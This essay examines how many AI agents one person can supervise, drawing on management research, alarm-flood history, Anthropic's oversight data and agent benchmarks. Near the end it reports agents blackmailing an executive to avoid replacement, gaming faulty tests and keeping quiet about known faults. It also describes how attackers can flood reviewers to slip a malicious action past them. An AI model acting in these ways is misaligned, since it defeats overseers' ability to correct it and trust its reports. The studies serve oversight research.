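Herbert Simon attacked the rule in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), arguing that it conflicts with management experts' other advice to keep the number of levels in an organisation to a minimum. Narrow spans require more levels, so two people in different branches have to pass a question up through more superiors to reach one they share, then wait for the answer to come back down. Neither piece of advice helps a manager decide how wide a span should be.

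A firm that let each person supervise at most five agents or people would need 24 first-line reviewers for its 120 agents, five team leaders above them and one person at the top. That is 30 people in three layers, compared with six people in two layers if each first-line reviewer takes 24 agents. The 24 reviewers would each have ten minutes of work an hour, and a request that went all the way up would have to wait for three people in turn.

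Real firms have rarely kept to the rule. Joan Woodward studied about 100 manufacturers in the English county of Essex in the 1950s and found that first-line supervisors had an average of about 48 subordinates in mass production, about 23 in firms that made single items or small batches, and about 15 in continuous processes such as chemical production. Neilson and Wulf reported in 2012 that the number of direct reports to chief executives of large American companies rose from about five in the mid-1980s to almost ten by the mid-2000s.

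According to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the average American manager now has 12 direct reports, nearly double the 2013 figure. A new engineering division at Meta has one manager for every 50 employees. A few very large teams can pull up the average, so the typical manager may have fewer than 12 reports.

These figures also show what firms chose, which may not be what worked. Lichtenberg cites a Gartner survey in which 75% of human resources leaders believed managers were already overwhelmed. Still, the limit can't be a fixed property of the human mind if it is five in one place and 48 in another. Woodward's results suggest that it depends more on the work.

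### How often subordinates need help

In Luis Garicano's economic model of a firm (2000), workers meet problems as they produce things, and some kinds of problem are much more common than others. Training everyone to solve the rare ones would be wasteful, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to a specialist, who passes up whatever is too hard. Every question takes up the specialist's time, even if the specialist doesn't know the answer.

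A specialist can therefore support roughly this many workers:

span = 1 / (time per question × questions per worker)

In the running example, a question takes two minutes to answer and each agent asks one an hour, so the span is 30. Keeping the reviewer's load at 80% reduces it to 24. If the agents ask twice as often, or each answer takes twice as long, the span falls to 12. The formula also fits Woodward's factories fairly well, because someone who repeats one operation all day seldom has a new problem to ask about.

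Answering an agent's question has to take less time than doing the job. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), handling a referral takes a fraction c of the time needed for a new piece of work, so one person can handle 1/c referrals in that time. When c reaches 1, the usual advantage of a hierarchy disappears. This could easily happen with agents, since checking a complicated program line by line may take as long as writing it.

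Some data support Garicano's model. In a study of American and European manufacturers, Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) found that software that gave managers and workers better information was associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control. Tools that made communication easier, such as company intranets, were associated with less autonomy. The theory predicts this difference, because people who know more ask less, while people who can ask easily have less reason to learn. Adding a convenient "ask a human" button to a firm's AI agents may likewise make them less autonomous. *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, describes the empirical literature as young but so far supportive of the general approach.

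Ide and Talamàs (2023) added AI agents to this kind of hierarchy in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They assume computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how much people and AI can do together. In their model, if the AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker, the most knowledgeable people stop helping human workers and support AI production instead, and some people move from routine work into solving problems. If the AI knows as much as a specialist, the least knowledgeable people take their questions to it, and some human specialists return to routine work.

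All the AI agents in Ide and Talamàs' model have the same knowledge. By Garicano's formula, they therefore all ask for help equally often, so a brilliant supervisor can oversee no more of them than an adequate one who answers at the same speed. Real supervisors can oversee more agents by changing what the agents know. If one of 24 agents running on the same model asks how to treat a damaged parcel, the supervisor can add the answer to the instructions they all share, whereas a specialist supervising 24 people might have to explain it to each of them.

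More capable agents don't always allow wider spans, because they may also be faster. Suppose an agent finishes ten tasks an hour and needs help with one in ten. Its replacement works three times as fast and needs help with only one in 20. The replacement asks 1.5 questions an hour instead of one, so a reviewer who could supervise 24 of the old agents can supervise only 16 of the new ones. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a formal model in which the best span also narrows at first, then widens, as automation of the workers' tasks increases. With enough automation, the hierarchy can collapse into a single layer of workers who never need to ask for help.

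Garicano's formula counts only the questions that workers ask, and agents don't always ask when they should. A supervisor also needs time to find mistakes that no agent reported, so one person can supervise fewer agents than the formula gives.

### Fan-out and the cost of waiting

Robotics researchers reached almost the same formula from the machine's side. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) asked how long a robot can go on working acceptably after its operator looks away, which they called neglect time. They compared this with the time the operator needs to get the robot going again. The number of robots that one operator can run is the fan-out:

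fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an agent works alone for 58 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is 60 / 2, or 30. This matches Garicano's result because both formulas divide a person's time by the time each subordinate takes up. Both also assume, optimistically, that the operator moves from one machine to the next at exactly the right moment.

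Cummings and Mitchell (2008) corrected for this in a study of people supervising several simulated drones. They added three kinds of waiting to the interaction time. A drone may wait while the operator works out what it was doing, while the operator deals with another drone, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Their version is:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + all waiting time) + 1

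The waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because of the time operators took to notice a problem. Cummings and Mitchell also examined a highly automated arrangement in which the operator dealt only with exceptions. The predicted number still fell by 36%, even though this arrangement should have removed most of the queueing.

If the agent in the example waits four minutes on average before its reviewer gets to it, the fan-out drops from 30 to about 11. But the reviewer isn't any busier, since a waiting agent doesn't take up anyone's attention. Using the lower number as the limit assumes that the wait is unacceptable. That is reasonable for drones, which keep using fuel in the air and may be flying towards danger. Most agents that are only waiting for permission can safely wait longer, so a firm could assign more of them to each reviewer.

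Experiments with people have also found limits. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked operators to redirect simulated missiles in flight while they handled other tasks. Performance held up with 8 or 12 missiles but fell with 16. It also fell once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. Applying that threshold to the running example would cut the reviewer's span from 24 agents to 21.

At the other extreme, Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that one person had supervised more than 100 drones and ground robots in American military field exercises. The supervisor could assign a prepared tactic to a group of vehicles, such as surrounding a building, rather than steer each one. Someone supervising AI agents could similarly give one instruction to 30 agents, but would then see much less of what each agent did.

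Designers should not use the dozen missiles or the 100 robots as a target for how many AI agents one person supervises. The missiles had a few well-defined tasks, and the operators knew what a missile could do. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on human supervision and notes that oversight declines when one operator monitors several machines under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. The review also supports Bainbridge's point that operators are less ready to take over when automation fails. The time available to step in is one of the best predictors of whether they succeed, and often matters more than experience.

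A firm that decides how many agents each reviewer can supervise by watching an ordinary afternoon will choose too high a number, because reviewers also need enough time to respond when three agents go wrong in the same hour.

### What Anthropic measured among its own staff

The most detailed figures on people who direct several AI agents come from Anthropic's study of its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

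Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that Anthropic calculated its six-to-one ratio of agents to employees by comparing the running time of agents that employees direct with an assumed 40-hour week for each employee. The ratio therefore means 240 agent-hours per employee each week, which an employee could reach with six agents during office hours or with an average of 1.4 agents running day and night. It doesn't show that each employee supervises six agents. It also leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, which are the hardest to supervise.

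Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that rate, only one of five open sessions has an agent working, on average. In terms of fan-out, some employees may already have more agents than they can keep busy, and starting another would mostly lengthen the wait. But the 80% doesn't separate waits for users who were overwhelmed from waits for users who were at lunch. It also can't be combined with the six-to-one ratio, because Anthropic excluded waits of more than 30 minutes from the running time.

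Employees also spend more of their sessions on what Anthropic calls meta-work, such as building tools to monitor agents, writing standing instructions and arranging for agents to check one another. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, mainly because of agent management. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

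This is the closest published figure to a measure of supervision effort, but it counts sessions, not the hours employees spent managing agents or the number of agents they managed. An engineer who writes one set of instructions for two agents would count the same as an engineer who writes one set for 200.

The volume of output gives a clearer sense of the limit. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, goes through the company's estimates of how long one person would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute:

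| Group | Reading time per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours |

An engineer who read for 40 hours could get through about 9% of the output. Much of it is of no lasting interest, so nobody needs to read it all. But engineers at Anthropic are clearly not supervising their agents by reading what the agents write. The number of agents they run depends on having tests, summaries and other agents decide what a person looks at.

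Deciding which agent to answer also takes time. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compares agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. Garicano's formula includes the time to answer each question but not the time to decide which to answer first. That time grows with the number of agents, unless they get better at describing how urgent their problems are.

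### How long agents can work alone

Neglect time ought to be easier to measure, since software records when each agent starts and stops. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the median stretch of work without human intervention was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025.

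If each stretch of autonomous work needs two minutes of human attention, the fan-out is 1.4 for a stretch of median length and 23.5 for one of 45 minutes. The same product could therefore keep one person fully occupied or let them run about two dozen copies. These figures are rough because a stretch often ends when the agent finishes a small job, not because it needs help. The data are also almost a year old, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

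*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* reports that between February and August 2025, the number of times a person stepped into a Claude Code session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the number of consecutive actions the agent took grew from 9.8 to 21.2. Longer runs should let one person supervise more agents if they take no more time to review than short ones. That seems unlikely, since an agent has more opportunities to go wrong in 21 actions than in ten.

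The number of agents a person can supervise also depends on how well they know the subject. Anthropic found that Claude does more work per instruction for users who know more about the subject, which suggests that an expert can run more agents than a merely adequate supervisor. An expert presumably gives clearer instructions and leaves the agent with fewer reasons to stop. Yet some employees told Anthropic they worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. If running many agents erodes the expertise it requires, a person may be able to supervise fewer agents in three years than they can now.

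### Working out a span without a measured one

Nobody has published a measured span of control for AI agents. To measure one, researchers would have to give the same people different numbers of agents, keep the tasks the same, and record how many errors got through and how long the agents waited. Cummings and Guerlain ran this kind of experiment with missiles instead of agents. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 practices for testing military AI systems but left out whether people can supervise such systems, partly because testing that requires experiments on people, which their collection didn't include. Any recommended number, whether five agents per person or 50, is therefore a guess or borrowed from another kind of work.

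A firm can still work out a provisional number from its own records. It needs to know how many minutes of attention each agent takes up per hour, including time spent checking work that no agent asked about. At 80% load, a reviewer has 48 minutes an hour to divide among them. Changing one assumption at a time in the running example gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Minutes per agent each hour | Agents per reviewer |
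|---|---|---|
| One two-minute request an hour | 2 | 24 |
| Each answer takes a minute longer, because the reviewer has to find their place | 3 | 16 |
| The reviewer also checks each agent's other work for two minutes an hour | 4 | 12 |
| Preset limits, with one request every ten hours | 0.2 | 240 |
| Preset limits, plus two minutes of checking an hour | 2.2 | About 22 |

Preset limits seem to allow ten times as many agents per reviewer, but two minutes of checking removes nearly all of the gain. Automated screening has the same problem because it also reduces the number of questions without reducing the amount of work that might be wrong. A single reviewer who supervises all 120 agents under preset limits can spend only 12 seconds an hour on unrequested checks of each one. The firm has to decide whether that is enough, since the answer can't be worked out from Garicano's formula or fan-out.

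The firm could then test its estimate with the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. It might give each reviewer 12 agents, then 24, and compare how many planted errors they catch. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 planted errors at each team size. If the firm planted one error for every 20 real requests, five reviewers with 24 agents each would get through 200 in about 33 working hours, and in twice that with 12 agents each. The trial should cover whole shifts, since scrutiny can decline over a session, and the firm would have to repeat it whenever a new model changed how fast the agents worked or how often they sent requests.

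## When do more alerts make oversight worse?

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a large trial in which reviewers answered requests, with one danger planted in each session. The reviewers caught few of the dangers, and even fewer after they had answered many requests. If answering requests wears people down, every extra alert makes them worse at catching dangers, and at some point adding alerts does more harm than good.

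### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

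The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. In the running example, a reviewer who gets 24 requests an hour reaches the fiftieth in just over two hours.

People would not have been much use as a second check either, since the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through.

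Fatigue explains only some of the missed commands. Testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, so keeping every session short would have raised the overall catch rate only from 13.6% to about 17%. The effect of seeing many prompts may also be smaller than it looks, because testers who got through more than 50 before the planted command may already have been the quickest to click through prompts.

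The kind of request also seems to matter. Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This is encouraging for approving whole plans, although users may reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because they noticed a danger. A better test would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people find it.

Many users have stopped reading prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and almost all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Past a certain point, more prompts can mean that people review fewer actions.

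Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each one for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The samples were not random, and people who choose auto mode may do different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

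The experiment is stronger evidence, but it has limits too. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and an engineer who recognises the company's customer database in a command would probably take more care. But people who know they are being evaluated might read more closely than usual. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results to explain why auto mode would become the default. It advises reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, which fits the results better if those reviews are rare and deliberate than if they come after dozens of other prompts.

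### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how fatigue changes the number of requests worth escalating. A screening program scores 125 actions by coding agents for risk and escalates those above a threshold. Turan had labelled 83 of the actions as dangerous, meaning that they needed either a person's approval or an outright block. The simulated reviewer catches every danger until the number of reviews passes a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per review:

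reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

It never falls below 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangers at the fiftieth review and one in five from the sixty-fifth. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangers through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through if everything is escalated |
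|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, a firm would miss fewer dangerous actions if it let 45 of the 125 actions proceed without review, even though some of those 45 are dangerous. The more usual calculation assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes. Turan made that assumption, weighted the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and found that the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

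These results come from simulated reviewers, not real people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the result follows directly from that assumption. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangers from the start. It also never recovers, so the model can't be used to work out how many alerts per hour are safe or how much a break would help. The model therefore doesn't justify setting a threshold at 64%.

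The model is more useful for working out which alerts do harm. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is about to do the fortieth review, with a long queue behind it, and has a 70% chance of catching a danger. The software then inserts an extra alert. This delays the next 25 reviews and makes each one two percentage points less reliable, a combined loss equal to half a perfect review. By this arithmetic, the extra alert does more harm than good if it is less than about 70% (0.5 ÷ 0.7) as likely to be genuine as the alerts it delays.

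So a firm gains by withholding alerts only if it can tell which ones are less likely to matter. If the screening program withheld alerts at random, the firm would catch more dangers by escalating everything, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one in five.

Anthropic's figures lead to the same conclusion with much lower catch rates. A reviewer with 24 requests an hour answers 192 in an eight-hour shift. As a rough approximation, suppose the reviewer catches 17% of the dangers in the first 50 requests and 5% in the rest:

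| What the reviewer sees | Share of all dangers caught |
|---|---|
| All 192 requests | 8% |
| The 50 riskiest, if they include 90% of the dangers | 15% |
| 50 chosen at random | 4% |

Good screening nearly doubles the number of dangerous requests that reviewers catch, but even the best result is poor. The same software would stop 90% of the dangerous requests if it blocked the 50 riskiest, though it would also block any harmless ones among them. Asking a person to approve those 50 instead would let through most of the dangerous requests that the software would have stopped. The testers' prompts didn't tell reviewers that a request was suspicious or why. Reviewers might do much better with that information, but a firm shouldn't count on this until it has tested it. Until then, it seems safer to block flagged actions by default and require a person to give a reason for releasing one.

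Attackers can also flood reviewers with alerts on purpose. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 routine ones got it approved 40% of the time when the software escalated most routine actions.

### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

Control rooms had trouble with floods of alarms long before anyone supervised AI agents. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut.

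The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes more than 100 alarms going off early in the accident, with no way for the operators to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell behind and at one point jammed. The operators thought the cooling system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The commission concluded that if they had left the water running, the core would have escaped damage even with a valve stuck open.

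The company that designed the control room had recognised that too many alarms were dangerous, but never solved the problem. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, even on ordinary days. An alarm that is always on gives the operator no new information and makes a new alarm harder to spot.

The alarms were only one of several causes. The operators' training and some of the emergency procedures were inadequate, and the light would have misled the operators even without the alarms. The flood of alarms probably made it harder to find the readings that contradicted the light.

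The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 involved a similar combination of problems. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the plant, and excessive alarms made the operators' response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

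An agent that reports a failed backup as successful misleads its reviewer much as the light at Three Mile Island misled the operators. The reviewer can discover the mistake only from another signal, such as a storage alert, and will probably miss that signal if 50 other alerts arrive in the same minute.

### What US regulators changed for shift supervisors

In July 1979 a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force published its first recommendations after the Three Mile Island accident, and several dealt with the attention of the person in charge. Early in the accident, the shift supervisor had apparently become absorbed in one set of controls, and he later left the control room to deal with a problem elsewhere in the plant. The task force regarded both as operators' work. It wanted supervisors to keep the broadest view of the plant, avoid becoming totally involved in any single operation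 during an emergency, and stay in the control room until someone authorised took over.

The task force also wanted to take other work away from supervisors, who were spending time on overtime schedules, meal money and maintenance requests. It proposed that each utility's senior officer for plant operations review these duties and give the distracting ones to people who were not on duty in the control room.

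Each shift would also have a technical advisor with a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, who would help diagnose the problem but would not touch the controls or give orders. The NRC task force rejected the cheaper option of an engineer on call because the advice would be most valuable in the first minutes. Anyone not needed to run the plant would stay out of the control room, and managers and engineers would work from a separate support centre.

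Later that year, the NRC (1979) told the licensees of all operating reactors to begin making these changes, with some flexibility in how they provided the technical advice. The NRC later issued requirements on both the advisors and the supervisors' administrative duties (NRC, *Task I.A.1*).

A firm with agents could copy most of this without changing any alerts. In the running example, a reviewer at 80% load has 12 spare minutes an hour. If status reports and access forms fill those minutes, the load reaches 100% and the queue never stabilizes, even though the agents send no more alerts than before.

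### The limits that industry adopted

The process industries later quantified how many alarms an operator can handle. An association of equipment users published the guideline EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. ABB, which makes control systems, says the two profoundly changed how engineers design alarms.

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the main targets. In steady operation, each operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. More than two alarms in ten minutes is poor. A flood begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in flood.

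Few plants seem to have come close. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) sets the recommendations beside the rates in different industries. Standing alarms are those that stay on because the fault persists:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
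| Standing alarms | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |

These plants kept running with six to 14 times the recommended number of alarms, so passing the limit doesn't necessarily cause sudden failure. The limit is better treated as the highest rate at which an operator still has time to deal with each alarm properly.

One alarm every ten minutes is six an hour, the same number that automated screening sends to the reviewer in the running example. Preset limits produce 12 an hour, which is at the edge of what the standards consider poor, and requiring approval for every action produces twice that, 24 for each reviewer. The comparison slightly overstates the load from approval gates, because a yes or no takes two minutes and an alarm may take ten. It fits reports of trouble better, because a reviewer has to investigate them. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its targets suit large plants with central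 control rooms and that other industries need to adjust them.

### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Intensive-care monitors in hospitals sound constantly, usually for no good reason. In a study cited by *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), only 6.4% of 11,591 alarms were clinically significant. Nurses respond much as Claude Code's users do. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms, and that nurses respond late and underestimate the relevant ones.

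In an American study, Clemenson and Tellson adjusted the heart-rate and breathing-rate settings on patient monitors by 15%. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports that alarms needing no action fell by 43% without compromising patient safety. A small change to a threshold can therefore remove a large share of unnecessary alarms, at least where many readings are just outside the old limits.

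Training can also help. In the 2021 study, observers recorded 694 alarms before nurses attended workshops and 522 afterwards, and the share of false alarms fell from 79.5% to 48.9%. The number of genuine alarms nearly doubled, from about 141 to 262, perhaps because patients were sicker in the later period or nurses set the monitors to catch more. The total fell by only a quarter, but the chance that an alarm was real rose from about one in five to one in two, which probably matters more to a nurse deciding whether to respond.

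*Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (2025) followed anaesthesia staff before and after a hospital changed how it managed alarms. In samples of 30, adverse outcomes linked to the threshold settings on monitors fell from 25 to 14, and those linked to staff's awareness of alarms fell from 23 to 11. But the study was small and covered one site, and staff may have been more careful later for other reasons.

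Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, changed the default alarm settings in a cardiac intensive care unit and gave staff a standard training session, but found that this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Patients may differ too much for general defaults to suit them all, and several hospitals have instead adjusted the alarm limits for each patient.

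Most hospitals in Israel have let only physicians change alarm thresholds, which limits how quickly staff can respond to a patient's needs, according to Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*. Firms may well make the same mistake with agents if they let only the security team adjust alerts, and not the reviewers who receive them. Reviewers could be allowed to adjust routine alerts, but not the few that protect against irreversible harm.

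### Reducing a flood

Repeated alerts are the easiest to remove. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with "bad actors", alarms that go off often and unnecessarily, because fixing a few of them can remove much of the load. Some switch on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around its limit. Engineers fix these by adding a short delay or by requiring the reading to move well back inside the limit before the alarm can sound again. An agent that retries a blocked download every 30 seconds could produce 120 alerts an hour, as many as the whole fleet in the running example. With a five-minute delay, it would produce one alert, and only if the problem lasted that long.

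Operators can also shelve a known nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time before the software turns it back on. This is much safer than setting a rule that always allows a command, as many Claude Code users do, because the rule stays in force even after the user has forgotten it.

Software can suppress an alert when another makes it redundant. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* gives the example of an alarm for a high level, which is no longer needed once the alarm for a very high level has sounded. Similarly, a warning that agents have spent 80% of their budget can disappear when they reach 100%. Software can also suppress alarms from equipment that is out of service and alarms that are normal in a particular mode, such as start-up.

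Grouping combines alerts that probably have one cause, such as the 120 that follow when the payment log fails. The group should show which agent reported the problem first, as "first-up" alarms do in process plants to help operators find the cause. Grouping can also hide an important report. If 119 agents report that the log is missing and one reports that somebody deleted it, the operator needs to see that one, so the software should list any reports that differ from the rest.

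The remaining alerts need to be ranked by priority. The industrial standards aim for about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. For a reviewer who gets 48 alerts in a shift, that means two or three high-priority ones. If half were labelled high priority, the label would no longer help the reviewer choose which to handle first. The HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* adds that alarms which help prevent major accidents require more administration and documentation than general ones. A firm could likewise require a written reason and regular tests for any alert that guards against irreversible harm.

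Ranking alerts is hard because people disagree about risk. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes and judge the same 125 actions. It rated 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Real reviewers may agree more or less than this, but a firm would do better to rank alerts by things that software can check, such as the sum of money involved or whether a backup exists, than by a reviewer's general sense of danger.

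A cap on alerts per hour is the bluntest method. The industrial limits are design targets, and a plant that exceeds them still sounds its alarms, though some systems automatically drop less important ones when the load gets too high. A firm that set a hard cap of six an hour for a reviewer who now gets 24 would have to decide what happens to the other 18. For permission requests, the agent can follow its safe default and the reviewer can read a summary later. For reports of trouble, the software could pause the agent. High-priority alerts should go through even after the cap is reached, or an early run of trivial ones could block them.

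A cap also depends on how alerts are ranked, since cutting off whichever arrive last is close to withholding them at random. The IChemE Safety Centre describes an easy check, which is to work out how the past month's or year's alarms would have looked under the proposed rules. A firm with agents can do this with its own records before it hides any alerts from a reviewer, to see whether those that preceded each known incident would still have got through.

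## Do the warnings that matter reach someone who can act?

A firm can replay its old alerts to check whether a new filter would have let the important ones through, but the replay won't reveal warnings that no agent raised or that someone received and didn't pass on. A warning can also be lost when a higher layer tones it down or dismisses it.

These losses multiply. If agents raise 80% of the problems they meet, reviewers pass on 80% of those, and the next level takes 80% of those seriously, 51% of the original problems get serious attention. Perfecting any one of the three stages would raise that to only 64%.

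### Agents that guess instead of asking

Agents are much better at doing a task than at noticing that they need help with it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, which answered only if the question concerned one of the missing facts. Each model had three attempts at a task. Three of the four models did as follows:

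| Task and model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
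| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

The fall in solved tasks overstates the problem, because an agent that missed a single fact failed the whole task. The share of missing facts that agents found is a fairer measure, but even the best result was only about six in ten. The agents also asked irrelevant questions. If 46% of the 120 requests an hour in the running example were irrelevant, reviewers would spend almost two hours of combined work every hour on those 55 requests.

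Even when reviewers ask a system for all its questions at the start, they have to stay available after approving its plan, because most gaps become visible once the work is under way. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not the databases, it asked about only 11% of the missing facts.

Newer models may well do better, and models seem to be trainable to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions, and it got better at asking and at solving the tasks, including in a field it hadn't trained on.

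An agent also has to judge when a question is worth someone's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the trade-off between needless stops and unnoticed faults to asking questions. An agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and told them how reliable each prediction was. They then found the reliability at which each model escalated half the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. A firm that swaps one model for another could therefore overwhelm its reviewers with escalations, or stop receiving them, without changing its rules.

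In 66% of the combinations of model and condition that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined, the model also behaved as if it were more accurate than it was. Stating the costs and giving the model time to reason raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. Further training brought another model to practically 100%, but only when it was told how reliable each prediction was. Agents at work are seldom given that figure, and without it the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

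### What a reporting channel changes

Sometimes the agent does notice the problem and works around it. Francesca Gomez has tested whether giving agents a trusted place to report trouble makes this less likely. In the first experiment, in 2025, an AI agent at a fictional company learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Across ten models and 66,600 runs, the agents used blackmail 38.73% of the time when they were offered no alternative. With a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.21%.

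The effect is huge, but much of it may come from the pause, which gave the agent a legitimate way to delay its replacement. The blackmail had the same purpose. A channel whose messages went unread might have a much smaller effect.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, moved to a more ordinary temptation. Eight models had to solve nine programming problems with faulty tests, which could reject a correct answer. An agent could cheat by writing in the expected answers or altering the tests. Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both:

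| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in its instructions | 16.9% |
| Reporting channel | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Channel and policy | 5.3% |

With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and only the two Gemini models still cheated. Agents that used the channel almost never cheated, and they identified the real fault in 153 of their 154 reports.

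Every test was faulty, yet even with the policy in place, agents used the channel to report a fault in only 26% of runs. Some may never have run into the fault. But a monitor that read the agents' reasoning and code comments found concerns about the tests in 44% of all runs, while only 12% of the submitted answers mentioned any, so the agents often knew something was wrong and didn't say so. Where the channel existed, the monitor alone identified the fault in 38% of runs, and the monitor and channel together identified it in 48%.

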